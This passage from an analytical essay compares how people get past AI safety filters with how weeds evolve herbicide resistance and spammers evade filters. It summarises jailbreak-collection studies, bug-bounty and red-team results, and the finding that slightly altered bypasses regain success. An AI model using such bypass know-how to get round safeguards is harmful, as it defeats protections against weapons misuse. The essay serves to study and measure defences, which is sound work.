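Most of these differences suggest that a filter should fail sooner than a herbicide, but human choice can delay the failure. Unlike a weed with a resistance gene, a person who finds a bypass can choose not to pass it on. They may, for example, want a reward for reporting it privately or fear that publicity will get it fixed. Most users also have no wish to make a weapon and never look for a bypass, and many of those who try one out of curiosity soon lose interest.

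### Selection or learning

Selection changes the mix of a population while its members stay as they are. Learning changes the members. An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the two effects. Let z be how often a technique succeeds, w the number of later uses that each use of it leads to, and Δz the change in its success rate when somebody copies and alters it. With bars for averages over all current uses, the average success rate changes from one round of attempts to the next by

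Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

The first term represents selection, and its covariance is positive if techniques that work better get copied more. The second term is the average change people make while copying, weighted by how often each technique is copied, and it includes the effects of learning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all attempts use technique A, which works 10% of the time, and half use technique B, which works 50% of the time. The average success rate is 30%. Each use of A leads to one later use of A, and each use of B leads to three later uses of B. If nobody changes either technique, three-quarters of the next attempts use B and the average rises to 40%, entirely through selection. If people also raise each technique's success rate by 20 percentage points when they copy it, the average rises to 60%. Of that 30-point increase, 20 points come from learning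 and 10 from selection.

The second term is almost zero for weeds. Mutation changes offspring in no particular direction, and most mutations that have an effect are harmful. For bypasses, the second term could easily be the larger one. So "learning" seems the better word for how bypasses arise, and "selection" is a reasonable word for how a few become common.

The overall success rate can also rise without any change in the techniques. If casual users give up after one refusal and determined ones carry on, the remaining attempts will come from more skilful people. A developer who looked only at that rate might wrongly conclude that people had learned to beat the filter.

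The more learning matters, the less useful the field model becomes. In that model, the speed of resistance depends on the share of weeds that farmers spray and the share of sprayed weeds that die. Learning depends on how many people are searching for ways around the filter, how skilled they are and how motivated they are. A hundred million extra users who ask only for recipes and homework help would greatly increase the number of prompts the filter checks but would add almost nothing to this learning.

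Because people learn, they can also use information about how a filter works, which a weed cannot do with a herbicide. A refusal that explains exactly what triggered it may help a user choose the next attempt, but a less detailed refusal is also less useful to honest users, who need some explanation. People also carry experience from one filter to the next. Someone who has beaten several filters knows where to start with a new one, whereas a weed that survives glyphosate by changing its EPSPS enzyme gains no protection from that change against a herbicide with a different target.

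### Spam filters

Spammers have faced automatic filters for much longer than chatbot users have. In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb measured how spam changed between January 2003 and January 2006. They used 495 rules from SpamAssassin, a free filter, most of them designed to recognise one trick or telltale feature. They applied these rules to an archive averaging about 39,000 spam messages a month and plotted how many messages matched each rule over time.

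In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated the study with 169,274 messages that reached South African mail servers between 2003 and 2007. They also report the original study's counts.

| Pattern over the period | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Died out or nearly so | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
| Persisted | 64 (13%) | 197 (32%) |
| Fluctuated or mixed | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

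In both studies, about half the techniques died out, but the agreement may be partly luck. Pu and Webb did not publish their exact method for classifying techniques, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own. Theirs could not count a technique as persistent if it was missing from the final month. They had only 3,385 messages in an average month, so a technique used in one of every 3,000 spam messages would be missing from a month that size about a third of the time by chance. Their method could also class a technique as extinct if it had hardly ever appeared.

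Neither set of counts shows that filters made spammers drop the techniques, since spammers might have dropped them anyway. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues looked for the filter's own effect. They ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. This let them compare how common each technique was before and after SpamAssassin began to detect it.

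Most spamming techniques became rarer after filters began detecting them. Subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1%, and one kind of faulty message label fell from 23% to 1%. A few techniques became more common, including forbidden characters in the subject line, which rose from 1% to 5%. The version released in January 2007, the best of the six, recognised more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Calais Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers noticed the new rules and changed their methods.

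SpamAssassin's rules plausibly made some spam tricks rarer, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and a trick at its peak is likely to become rarer whether or not anyone detects it. A fairer test would compare these tricks with equally popular ones for which the developers wrote no rules. Calais Guerra and colleagues had no such comparison group, so some of the declines they measured might have happened even without the filter.

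The way the filter works helps explain why some techniques persist. SpamAssassin gives points for each rule that a message matches and normally blocks it at a total of five. A message can therefore use a known trick and still get through, which makes selection against any one trick rather weak. Some rules also stay useful for a long time even though spammers can read them. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) describes a public rule that matched 17% of a large spam collection and no legitimate mail. The author chose it to show that very successful rules can last, so it is weak evidence about the typical rule. But Sullivan, in an earlier analysis that Calais Guerra and colleagues cite, also called the volatility of spam a myth and found that most of the variation in a sample of 2,500 spam messages had nothing to do with time.

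Spammers also used old and new techniques at the same time. In 2010 the newest version of SpamAssassin was the best detector for about 60% of spam, while older versions did better on the rest. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers were still using old bulk-mail software or still believed that old tricks worked. The use of old software looks more like inheritance than learning, since a program repeats its built-in tricks in every message until somebody replaces it. Other spammers appeared to return to a trick from 2006 once newer rules had become worse at catching it. A developer who retrains an AI filter on recent bypasses should therefore check that it still stops the old ones.

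### Instagram's restricted tags

In 2012 Instagram blocked searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied what users did next, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They found an average of about 40 altered spellings for each of 17 restricted tags, and the alterations became more complicated over time. Participation and support were 15–30% higher in the groups that used the altered tags. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts with these tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community.

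All of Lewontin's conditions are visible here. Spellings varied, people copied them from each other's posts, and spellings that were not on Instagram's list remained searchable while the originals did not. The higher level of support does not prove that the restrictions made anyone more committed, because people with a mild interest may have stopped posting when the familiar tags disappeared, leaving a smaller group that had been more extreme all along. Such selection among users would make the remaining posts more extreme on average even if nobody's views had changed.

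Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) tracked the spellings in more than two million posts from the same community in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*. Altered spellings became more frequent and moved further from the originals. Newcomers drove much of this change by adopting the most altered spellings as they joined. They can't have learned these spellings from years of their own failed searches, so they presumably copied them from posts they had seen. Newcomers who used the more altered spellings tended to stay active longer, and posts with those spellings received more likes.

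The likes make it harder to tell what effect the filter had. Once a spelling is missing from the list, changing it further adds no protection, yet people kept changing spellings. Members may have come to like unusual spellings as a sign of belonging. Instagram's restrictions could have started the change, and the community's approval could have continued it. Neither study compared the community with a similar one that had no restrictions, so they can't separate the two causes.

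Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable but showing links to organisations that help people with eating disorders. Users would then have less reason to invent new spellings, though the harmful posts would be easier to find. An AI developer could not do the same with instructions for a nerve agent, because the answer itself is dangerous. Instagram's filter was also far easier to evade than a modern classifier because it only checked tags against a list. Changing one letter was enough to get past it, whereas a classifier trained on many examples can recognise misspellings that were not in its training data. How quickly Instagram's users got round the list is therefore a poor guide to how quickly people will get round a classifier.

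## Have AI safety filters become less effective as people probed them?

Landau and colleagues could measure glyphosate's decline because the herbicide stayed the same for 25 years while the weeds changed. AI developers, by contrast, retrain their classifiers and replace their models, often within months, while users look for new bypasses. Whether an unaltered filter gets easier to beat as people learn about it is therefore a separate question from whether developers who keep altering their filters stay ahead. The herbicide trials tested the first question for glyphosate, but most of the published measurements of AI filters are about the second.

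### Bypasses shared online in 2022 and 2023

People began posting bypasses for ChatGPT within weeks of its release. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 of them for *Do Anything Now*, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from forums, chat groups, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Of the 803 accounts that shared a bypass, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept working on bypasses for more than 100 days, and the busiest shared 36 over 250 days.

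Shen and colleagues sorted the collection into 131 families with similar wording. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine members. On average, each of these small families came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while each of the 11 larger ones came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copied and varied the bypasses that worked, while the others soon vanished. That would be selection among techniques, but their tests support it only weakly. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, bypasses from the large families succeeded 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a sample from the smaller ones, which is too small a difference to explain much of the gap in popularity.

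Shen and colleagues found that five bypasses succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for over 240 days. A bypass can stay online after it stops working, so they also tested the five on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. They used 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, from fraud to political campaigning. The model answered many of these without any bypass.

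| Version of GPT-3.5 | Questions answered with no bypass | Average success, 55 bypasses from large families | Best of the 55 | Average success, 129 other bypasses | Best of the 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Hardly anything changed between March and June, but after June most of the bypasses stopped working. The November version was four times as likely to answer a question asked plainly as one asked with a well-known bypass. It even refused to add one and one when the request included a bypass that had stopped working. OpenAI had apparently found a way to recognise the bypasses themselves, while its treatment of harmful questions asked plainly stayed the same.

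This protection was fairly easy to get around. When Shen and colleagues slightly altered the bypasses, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the kind of alteration, and the best result rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten tries to do better than the unaltered text.

The less popular bypasses survived the November change somewhat better, perhaps because OpenAI had seen fewer of them. Glyphosate kills a weed with a rare trait as readily as one with a common one, but a developer can block only the bypasses it knows about or can anticipate. Some users seem to have understood this. Members of one chat group asked each other not to post their bypasses publicly, and their family of bypasses took 109 days to reach the prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

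There is also some evidence that people adapted to the filter, but not that they got better at bypassing it. Bypasses grew longer over the year, with peaks in June, September and November, the months when OpenAI released updated models. But longer bypasses were not significantly more successful, and the newest families of bypasses did not necessarily work better than the old ones. People presumably wrote the newer bypasses for whichever version was current, so testing them on the March version may underestimate their effectiveness.

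### Anthropic's contest and public demonstration

In a contest run by Anthropic, invited testers found no universal bypass in more than 3,000 hours. The company then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so the demonstration tested a fixed filter, but only for a week.

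The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model and spent about 3,700 hours on the task. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their bypasses to be universal and another to be borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

The filter was exactly as strong on the seventh day as on the first, but the participants knew more by then. All four successes came in the last two days, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each were equally likely to fall on any day. The days were not equally likely, though, because everyone had to work through the levels in order and Anthropic announced its prizes only on the third day. Learning and extra motivation can explain the timing even if no participant passed a successful bypass to another.

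The one universal bypass found in the second trial, after none in the first, doesn't show that the classifiers had become weaker either, because the difference could be chance. If people find one per 3,700 hours on average, 3,000 hours of testing will produce none about 44% of the time. The trials also used different questions. The invited testers faced ten, which covered several kinds of weapon.

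Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Outside a demonstration, the company could also investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the classifiers when somebody found a weakness.

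### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute measures the strength of a filter by how long its own experts take to find a universal bypass. Its December 2025 trends report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get the first system to answer questions about biological misuse, and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to do the same with the second. The two bypasses worked about equally well.

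Some of that increase came from fixing a bypass that was already public. The tester only had to find and apply this ten-minute bypass to break the first system, but had to invent a new one for the second. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to break the second system.

Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the institute doesn't name them, so the difference may reflect which companies built them as much as when they were tested. The same report found that some very recent systems could still be bypassed with simple, widely available methods, while others took specialists many hours. The progress is also concentrated in biology, which companies have defended most heavily. Still, this progress is the opposite of what happens when weeds develop resistance to a herbicide, as weeds that survive it then become easier to find.

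Hours of expert time will become a less useful measure as programs take over the search for bypasses. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an automated technique that generates universal bypasses against the best-defended systems. Developers automate the search too, and OpenAI reports spending over 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal bypasses of GPT-5.6. That figure measures total search effort. An estimate of the cost per bypass, such as the one Timm and colleagues made, is more useful for comparing filters.

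### Four classifier designs compared

In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues reported how Anthropic's older classifiers and three successors held up against paid testers. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", which they defined as bypasses that drew answers to at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards.

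| Design | Testers' queries | Serious weaknesses | Queries per weakness | Bypasses that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with prompts and answers checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

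On these figures, the final system is nearly four times as hard to beat as the older design, but the counts are very small. If the final system were no better than the older one, testers would have found an average of 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, in which testers found eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries. If all four designs were equally strong, the older one would do this badly or worse in only about one comparison in 20. The newer designs are probably better than the older one, but the table isn't enough to rank them against each other.

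The tests also differed in ways that could have biased the results in either direction. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with marking guides, all of which should have helped them. It also stopped counting queries against a limited allowance. Testers may then have sent more careless queries, which would lower the number of discoveries per query even if the filter were no stronger. The classifiers guarded different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much for the comparison between the first two designs.

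The count of zero for the third design includes only universal bypasses found within the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A contest measures what its entrants can do for the money on offer. People who don't enter may be better at finding bypasses, and further testing by the same entrants would not reveal that.

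Times to discovery are also easy to misread. The person who found the one serious weakness in the final system reported spending 30 hours on it, but all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. The 30-hour figure leaves out the time spent by everyone who failed. In the first contest, invited testers spent over 3,000 hours on the older design and found nothing, while in later tests, testers found four universal bypasses in an average of 27 hours each. The older design did not collapse between these tests, because the 27-hour average also leaves out the time of testers who failed.

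It is fairer to compare bypasses per attempt. The public demonstration produced one universal bypass in about 300,000 chats, and the later tests of the older design produced four in 695,000 queries, or one in 174,000. At the earlier rate, 695,000 queries would have produced 2.3 bypasses on average, and four or more about one time in five. The filter may have become less effective, since testers had more experience by then and Anthropic's further testing had revealed two new classes of attack, but these numbers are too small to establish that it did. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that bypasses "evolved to exploit previously unidentified vulnerabilities" as models became more robust, which means that attackers discovered weaknesses the design had from the beginning.

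### From tests to everyday traffic

How often a chatbot's users discover a serious weakness depends almost entirely on what share of prompts are serious attempts at a bypass, which the published tests do not estimate. Suppose a chatbot answers a billion prompts a day, an invented round number. If one prompt in 100,000 were a serious attempt, there would be 10,000 attempts a day and, at one discovery per 198,000 attempts, one discovery every 20 days. If the share were one in ten million, a discovery would take more than five years. Dividing all billion prompts by 198,000 would give about 5,000 discoveries a day, which is wrong mainly because nearly everybody is asking about something else.

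Cunningham and colleagues faced a small version of this problem. Some people used the free access for ordinary work, so the researchers counted only queries from testers whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. Counting everyone's queries would have made the filter look stronger without changing the number of bypasses.

One tester's queries also build on each other, so 100,000 people who each try twice and give up would probably find far fewer ways past the filter than one person who makes 200,000 attempts. The rate at which persistent testers find them therefore can't be applied to casual users.

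Testers usually get help that attackers don't. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that government testers could see the classifiers' scores, which let them refine an attack even when it failed. An ordinary user sees only that the request failed.

Other differences make real use more dangerous than the tests. A test ends after some weeks, and its participants report what they find. Somebody who finds a bypass in ordinary use can keep it or share it, and people may use one shared bypass to get any number of harmful answers. Even an accurate rate of queries per discovery is therefore a poor guide to how many harmful answers people obtain.

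### What a bypass costs in answer quality

Getting past a filter can make the model's answers worse. In the tests on Claude Opus 4 mentioned at the start, two bypasses reduced the model's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first bypass therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. A person who used the first bypass to plan an experiment would get very poor advice.

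But these are only two examples, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to develop bypasses that preserve more of the model's ability. Others may have done so already. AISI found that the forbidden information it obtained with universal bypasses was nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. The results may differ because the two bypasses tested on Opus 4 had to disguise the exchange from a classifier, while many of the systems AISI tested had weaker filters. If so, a strong filter does some good even when it fails, because the only methods that get past it make the answers worse.

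The fitness costs of glyphosate resistance vary just as widely. Researchers detected none in Palmer amaranth but found severe ones in some goosegrass. A fitness cost can make resistant weeds die out when farmers pause glyphosate use. A loss of answer quality cannot do the same to bypasses during a pause in filtering, because nobody uses a bypass where there is no filter. Lower answer quality only gives people a reason to prefer another bypass or chatbot.

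The quality of the answers a bypass produces also affects whether testers count it as a success. Anthropic counts a bypass only if the answers have at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. OpenAI first checks whether a bypass gets the model to do things its policies forbid, and then how much ability the model loses. One filter can therefore have fewer recorded bypasses than another partly because its developer requires better answers before counting one.

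### Old attacks on new models

OpenAI has tested successive models on the same set of attacks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives the share that each model refused with the production classifiers switched off.

| Subject of the attacks | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Severe violence | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
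| Cyber attacks | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The jump is much larger than any in Anthropic's tests, but the way OpenAI made the set of attacks exaggerates it. Other AI models generated the attacks to beat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. Similarly, if researchers collected seed only from weeds that survived glyphosate and then compared glyphosate with a new herbicide on the seedlings, the new herbicide would look far better, even if other weeds could easily survive it.

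OpenAI took some precautions against this. Half of the attacks came from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training. In a separate test, attackers could change their approach in response to the model's answers, and Astra again did better than its predecessors. Such tests matter because defences tested only on known attacks look stronger than they are, as Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Anthropic's own classifiers, warning that developers who rely only on artificial test cases can end up with a filter fitted to those cases.

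Four private firms also attacked Astra with its safeguards on. They could see which stage of the defences had blocked each attempt, but found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new bypasses that got the model to help with cyber attacks, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI also retried older bypasses and found no important case in which the new model did worse.

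According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, states that the British institute found universal bypasses for cyber attacks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Months later, Astra withstood testing by the four firms. The defence may have improved between releases, but the four firms may also have been less skilled than the institute or had less time.

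### Filters that nobody updates

All of these studies changed something that the herbicide trials held constant, or lasted far less time.

| Study | What people tried to get past | How the attackers or weeds changed |
|---|---|---|
| Landau and colleagues' herbicide trials | The same herbicide for 25 years | Each year's weeds descended from earlier survivors |
| Shen and colleagues | Three versions of one model | The same bypasses each time, then altered copies |
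| Anthropic's public demonstration | The same classifiers for a week | Participants learned as they went |
| AISI | Two different systems | Experts looked for a bypass for each system |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Four successive designs | Testers looked for bypasses for each design |
| OpenAI's fixed set of attacks | Successive models | The same attacks each time |

Testing old bypasses on new filters shows whether developers have fixed known weaknesses. To find out whether a filter becomes less effective over time, researchers would have to test each year's new bypasses on an old filter, which none of the AI studies in the table does over several years. The nearest equivalent comes from spam. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that one version of SpamAssassin that they tested recognised a much smaller share of spam from 2007 than of spam from 2006, a drop of more than half. The filter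 had not changed, but part of the decline may be because its developers had seen the 2006 messages when they wrote the rules.

Researchers could run the same kind of test on a language model if a developer kept an old classifier and model available. Each year they would give new testers the same budget, prizes and questions, and let them use everything published since the last round. They would also need to have the same testers try to bypass a current filter. Otherwise, a faster bypass of the old one might only mean that this year's testers were better.

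Some models do stay fixed after release, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy that the developer can't repair. But AISI notes that people can cheaply remove the trained refusals from such a model and switch off any separate classifier. They therefore have little reason to search for a bypass, so attacks on these models would be weak evidence of how long a filter lasts when users can't remove it.

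Companies often change the filters on their commercial chatbots. In May 2025, Anthropic was already paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for bypasses of its classifiers, and it had several ways to respond quickly if one appeared. A company that finds and responds to bypasses well may never see the decline in effectiveness that an unchanged copy of its filter would suffer. The improvement AISI measured could therefore have occurred even if each individual filter became easier to beat from the day of its release.

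A decline in a filter's effectiveness would also be harder to see than herbicide resistance in a field, where the surviving weeds are easy to spot among the dead ones. When a bypass works, the classifier labels the exchange as ordinary. Developers can search their records afterwards, but what they find depends on what they recognise as harmful. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that after a researcher shared examples of apparently dangerous output from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The company also reviewed recent use more widely and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content. This is reassuring only about the kinds of misuse that Anthropic knows how to look for.

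Filters can also fail without anyone adapting to them. Cunningham and colleagues report that faults in the software around the classifiers sometimes worked as bypasses during Anthropic's tests. Such a fault is like a blocked spray nozzle, which lets weeds survive without being resistant. They die at the next spraying if someone clears the nozzle. Including these failures in a count of successful bypasses would overstate how far attackers had learned to beat the filter itself.

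## Do several different defences last longer than one?

AI developers stack defences because they expect each one to fail sometimes. Farmers use several herbicides for the same reason, and weed scientists have studied for decades how long this delays resistance. The delay depends on whether farmers apply the herbicides together or in turn, and on whether a single trait can protect a weed from all of them.

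### Mixtures and rotations

A rotation applies two herbicides in alternate years, and a mixture applies both in the same spray. The weed scientist Patrick Tranel, quoted in *Three reasons why mix and rotate herbicides is better than just rotate* (Newman and Busi, 2016), describes the difference as "Rotating buys you time, mixing buys you shots." In the simple model of selection, a herbicide that reaches every weed and kills 95% of the ordinary ones fails after five sprays. If a farmer alternates two such herbicides, the first fails in the ninth year and the second in the tenth. The farmer would also get ten years by using the first until it failed and then switching to the second.

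Rotating herbicides would work better if resistant plants became much less common in the years without the herbicide they resist, but in waterhemp they decline little. Quinn, in *Herbicide rotation ineffective against resistance in waterhemp*, describes a test by Wu, Tranel and colleagues at the University of Illinois. They crossed ordinary females with males that resisted five herbicides, sowed 45,000 of the seeds in a greenhouse and grew six generations without spraying. Most of the resistance traits stayed about as common. The share of plants with extra copies of the EPSPS gene fell by about 15% per generation, which leaves 38% of the original share after six. A single spray that kills 95% of ordinary plants multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary plants by 20, so it would more than reverse that decline.

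A mixture works differently because a plant has to survive both herbicides on the same day. Suppose one weed seed in a million has a trait that protects it from herbicide A, and one in a million has an unrelated trait that protects it from herbicide B. Only one seed in a trillion would have both. A field of 100 hectares with 100 seeds per square metre contains 100 million seeds. About 100 of them could survive A and another 100 could survive B, but the chance that the field contains a seed able to survive both is only one in 10,000.

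*From knowledge to action*, a review of how weeds resist herbicides, does the same calculation with different numbers and notes that the calculation assumes the two kinds of resistance evolve independently. The table shows what happens to the 100-hectare field when that assumption fails, or when one of the herbicides has already stopped working.

| Weeds in the field | Seeds that can survive the mixture | Expected number in the field |
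|---|---|---|
| A separate one-in-a-million trait for each herbicide | 1 in a trillion | 0.0001 |
| The same, plus one seed in a billion with a trait that defeats both | about 1 in a billion | 0.1 |
| The same, plus one seed in a million with a trait that defeats both | about 1 in a million | 100 |
| A fifth of the weeds already resist A | 1 in 5 million | 20 |
| All the weeds already resist A | 1 in a million | 100 |

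If a trait that defeats both herbicides is as common as a trait that defeats one, the second herbicide adds almost nothing. Even if the trait that defeats both is a thousand times rarer, it is still a thousand times as common as the two separate traits together. The last two rows show why farmers gain little by adding a new herbicide to one that has failed. Newman and Busi give the example of spraying glyphosate and then paraquat on weeds that already resist glyphosate. Only the paraquat works, so all the selection is for paraquat resistance.

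*Herbicides used in combination can reduce the probability of herbicide resistance* (Diggle, Neve and Smith, 2003) simulated the use of two herbicides on fields of different sizes, all with the same density of seeds and with resistance genes at a frequency of one in a million. When farmers used both herbicides every year on 100 hectares or less, weeds seldom became resistant to both within 50 years. When farmers alternated them, resistance to both almost always appeared on 100 hectares, but seldom on one hectare or less. A single hectare starts with only about one seed resistant to each herbicide, and the plant that grows from it may easily die before it leaves offspring.

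A more detailed simulation found an even larger difference. Lauenroth and Gokhale (2023), in *Theoretical assessment of persistence and adaptation in weeds with complex life cycles*, modelled 30 years of spraying against johnsongrass, a perennial that spreads by seed and by underground stems. They used two herbicides that block different enzymes, neither of them glyphosate. Resistant plants became established in about 29% of runs with either one herbicide or a rotation, however often the farmer switched, but in only 0.02% with a mixture. Resistance to both herbicides was more common with annual rotation (24% of runs) than with one herbicide (17%), although populations that became resistant under rotation were sparser after 50 years.

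The mixture did so well in this model largely because it shrank the population quickly. If two herbicides each kill 95% of plants and act independently, together they kill 99.75%, leaving few survivors in which a new mutation can arise. But Lauenroth and Gokhale left out of their model any trait that protects against both herbicides, although they note that such traits have contributed to resistance to the same two herbicide groups in ryegrass. Their 0.02% therefore applies to the most favourable case for a mixture, which is the first row of the table.

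### What happened on Illinois farms

*Managing the evolution of herbicide resistance* (Evans, Tranel and colleagues, 2016) looked for these effects in the records of 105 grain farms in central Illinois. The records covered more than 500 site-years (one site-year is one field for one season). Some fields in the area had no weeds, while in others glyphosate-resistant waterhemp had grown taller than the crop. The researchers compared 66 possible explanations for the difference, including soil, landscape and how farmers managed weeds.

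How farmers managed their fields predicted resistance best, according to *Slowing the Evolution of Weed Resistance to Herbicides* (Hager, 2015), which describes a study Hager co-wrote. Resistant waterhemp was most common where farmers had used glyphosate in more than 75% of seasons, used few modes of action in a year and changed herbicides annually. Fields that received an average of 2.5 modes of action per spraying were 83 times less likely to develop resistant waterhemp within four to six years than fields that received 1.5. Having a neighbour with resistant waterhemp made little difference.

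The figure of 83 probably comes from a curve fitted to the data, since 105 farms are too few to measure such a ratio directly. If half of the farms averaging 1.5 modes of action had resistant waterhemp, a rate 83 times lower would be 0.6%, or less than one farm in 105. The farmers also chose their own herbicides, and some may have started switching every year because they had already noticed weeds surviving. In that case, resistance led to rotation. The study is good evidence that annual rotation did not protect these fields, but weaker evidence that it made resistance worse.

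An experiment by Hugh Beckie and Xavier Reboud avoids that problem because the researchers chose the treatments. According to Potato Grower's *Is More Really More* (2016), using a herbicide alone once in four years increased the production of resistant weed seed nearly eightfold. When the researchers used it every year but mixed it with another effective herbicide, resistant weeds were statistically no more common than if they had never used it. Newman and Busi report a similar result from preliminary modelling. In the model, when trifluralin was used one year in four, in rotation with other herbicides, one of the herbicides failed within about 11 years. When it was used two years in three, always with a partner, the first failure came after 22 years.

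In the 25 years of herbicide trials that Landau and colleagues analysed, a herbicide applied before glyphosate kept fields clean as glyphosate became less effective. Hager reports that in Illinois, a lack of effective mixtures predicted resistance better than a lack of herbicides that stay active in the soil. A soil herbicide followed by glyphosate alone may keep a field clean for years, but weeds that come up late are still exposed only to glyphosate.

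### Weeds that survive the whole mixture

Two herbicides in one tank can act on a particular weed like a single herbicide. Wrubel and Gressel (1994), in *Are Herbicide Mixtures Useful for Delaying the Rapid Evolution of Resistance?*, write that to protect a vulnerable herbicide, its partner should kill the same weeds, stay active for as long, act on a different target and break down in a different way. Ideally, plants that resist the first herbicide should also be unusually sensitive to the second.

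Weeds evolve resistance to ALS inhibitors more readily than to any other herbicides. None of the herbicides that people had proposed combining with them controlled common cocklebur in soybeans as well as two of the widely used ALS inhibitors did. All of these partners wore off sooner, so weeds that germinated late in the season were exposed only to the ALS inhibitor. In wheat, a single family of enzymes breaks down nearly all the usable herbicides, so a weed that made more of these enzymes might survive almost any combination.

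How well a mixture slows resistance also depends on the dose. In *Herbicide mixtures at high doses slow the evolution of resistance*, Lagator, Vogwill and colleagues (2013) grew 114 populations of a single-celled alga for 15 weeks with atrazine, glyphosate and carbetamide, alone or combined. In pairs, the herbicides stopped growth at only 45% of the doses they needed alone, but mixing them at these low doses did not slow the evolution of resistance, and resistance to some of them evolved faster. Mixtures worked best when each herbicide was at or near the dose that stops growth by itself. Research on antibiotics suggests this is because, once a cell resists one ingredient, the remaining dose of the other is too small to stop it.

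Comont, Lowe and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of generalist resistance to herbicide mixtures reveals a trade-off*, found signs that herbicide mixtures may favour weeds with more general resistance. They sprayed plants from 132 populations of black-grass from English wheat fields with three herbicides, none of them glyphosate, and 79% of the populations resisted all three. Where farmers had used more mixtures, the changes in target enzymes that protect against one kind of herbicide were rarer, but the plants contained more of a protein associated with a general ability to detoxify herbicides, including ones with different modes of action.

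These two effects seem to have cancelled out for two of the herbicides, because resistance to them was equally common however much farmers had mixed. Resistance to the third, cycloxydim, was less common where farmers had used more mixtures, as expected, because black-grass resisted it only through changes in the target enzyme. The link between mixing and the detoxifying protein is fairly weak. If mixing had no effect, a link at least as strong would appear by chance about one time in 25. Comont and colleagues do not claim to have proved that mixing was the cause, but they cite experiments with a similar outcome. For instance, bacteria exposed to two antibiotics together evolved resistance to a broader range of drugs than bacteria exposed to one.

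The black-grass results led Hager, one of the Illinois scientists, to warn against relying too much on the team's own advice. Hager (2023) writes in *Recommendations to Manage Herbicide-Resistant Weeds* that the earlier study concerned waterhemp with changes affecting glyphosate's target, and that nobody had similar data for weeds that detoxify herbicides. Some waterhemp now resists herbicides it has never been exposed to. University of Illinois' *Tank-mixing herbicides may not be enough to avoid herbicide resistance* adds that the species has evolved resistance to at least seven modes of action. Hager says the only certain method is to stop surviving weeds from setting seed, by whatever means.

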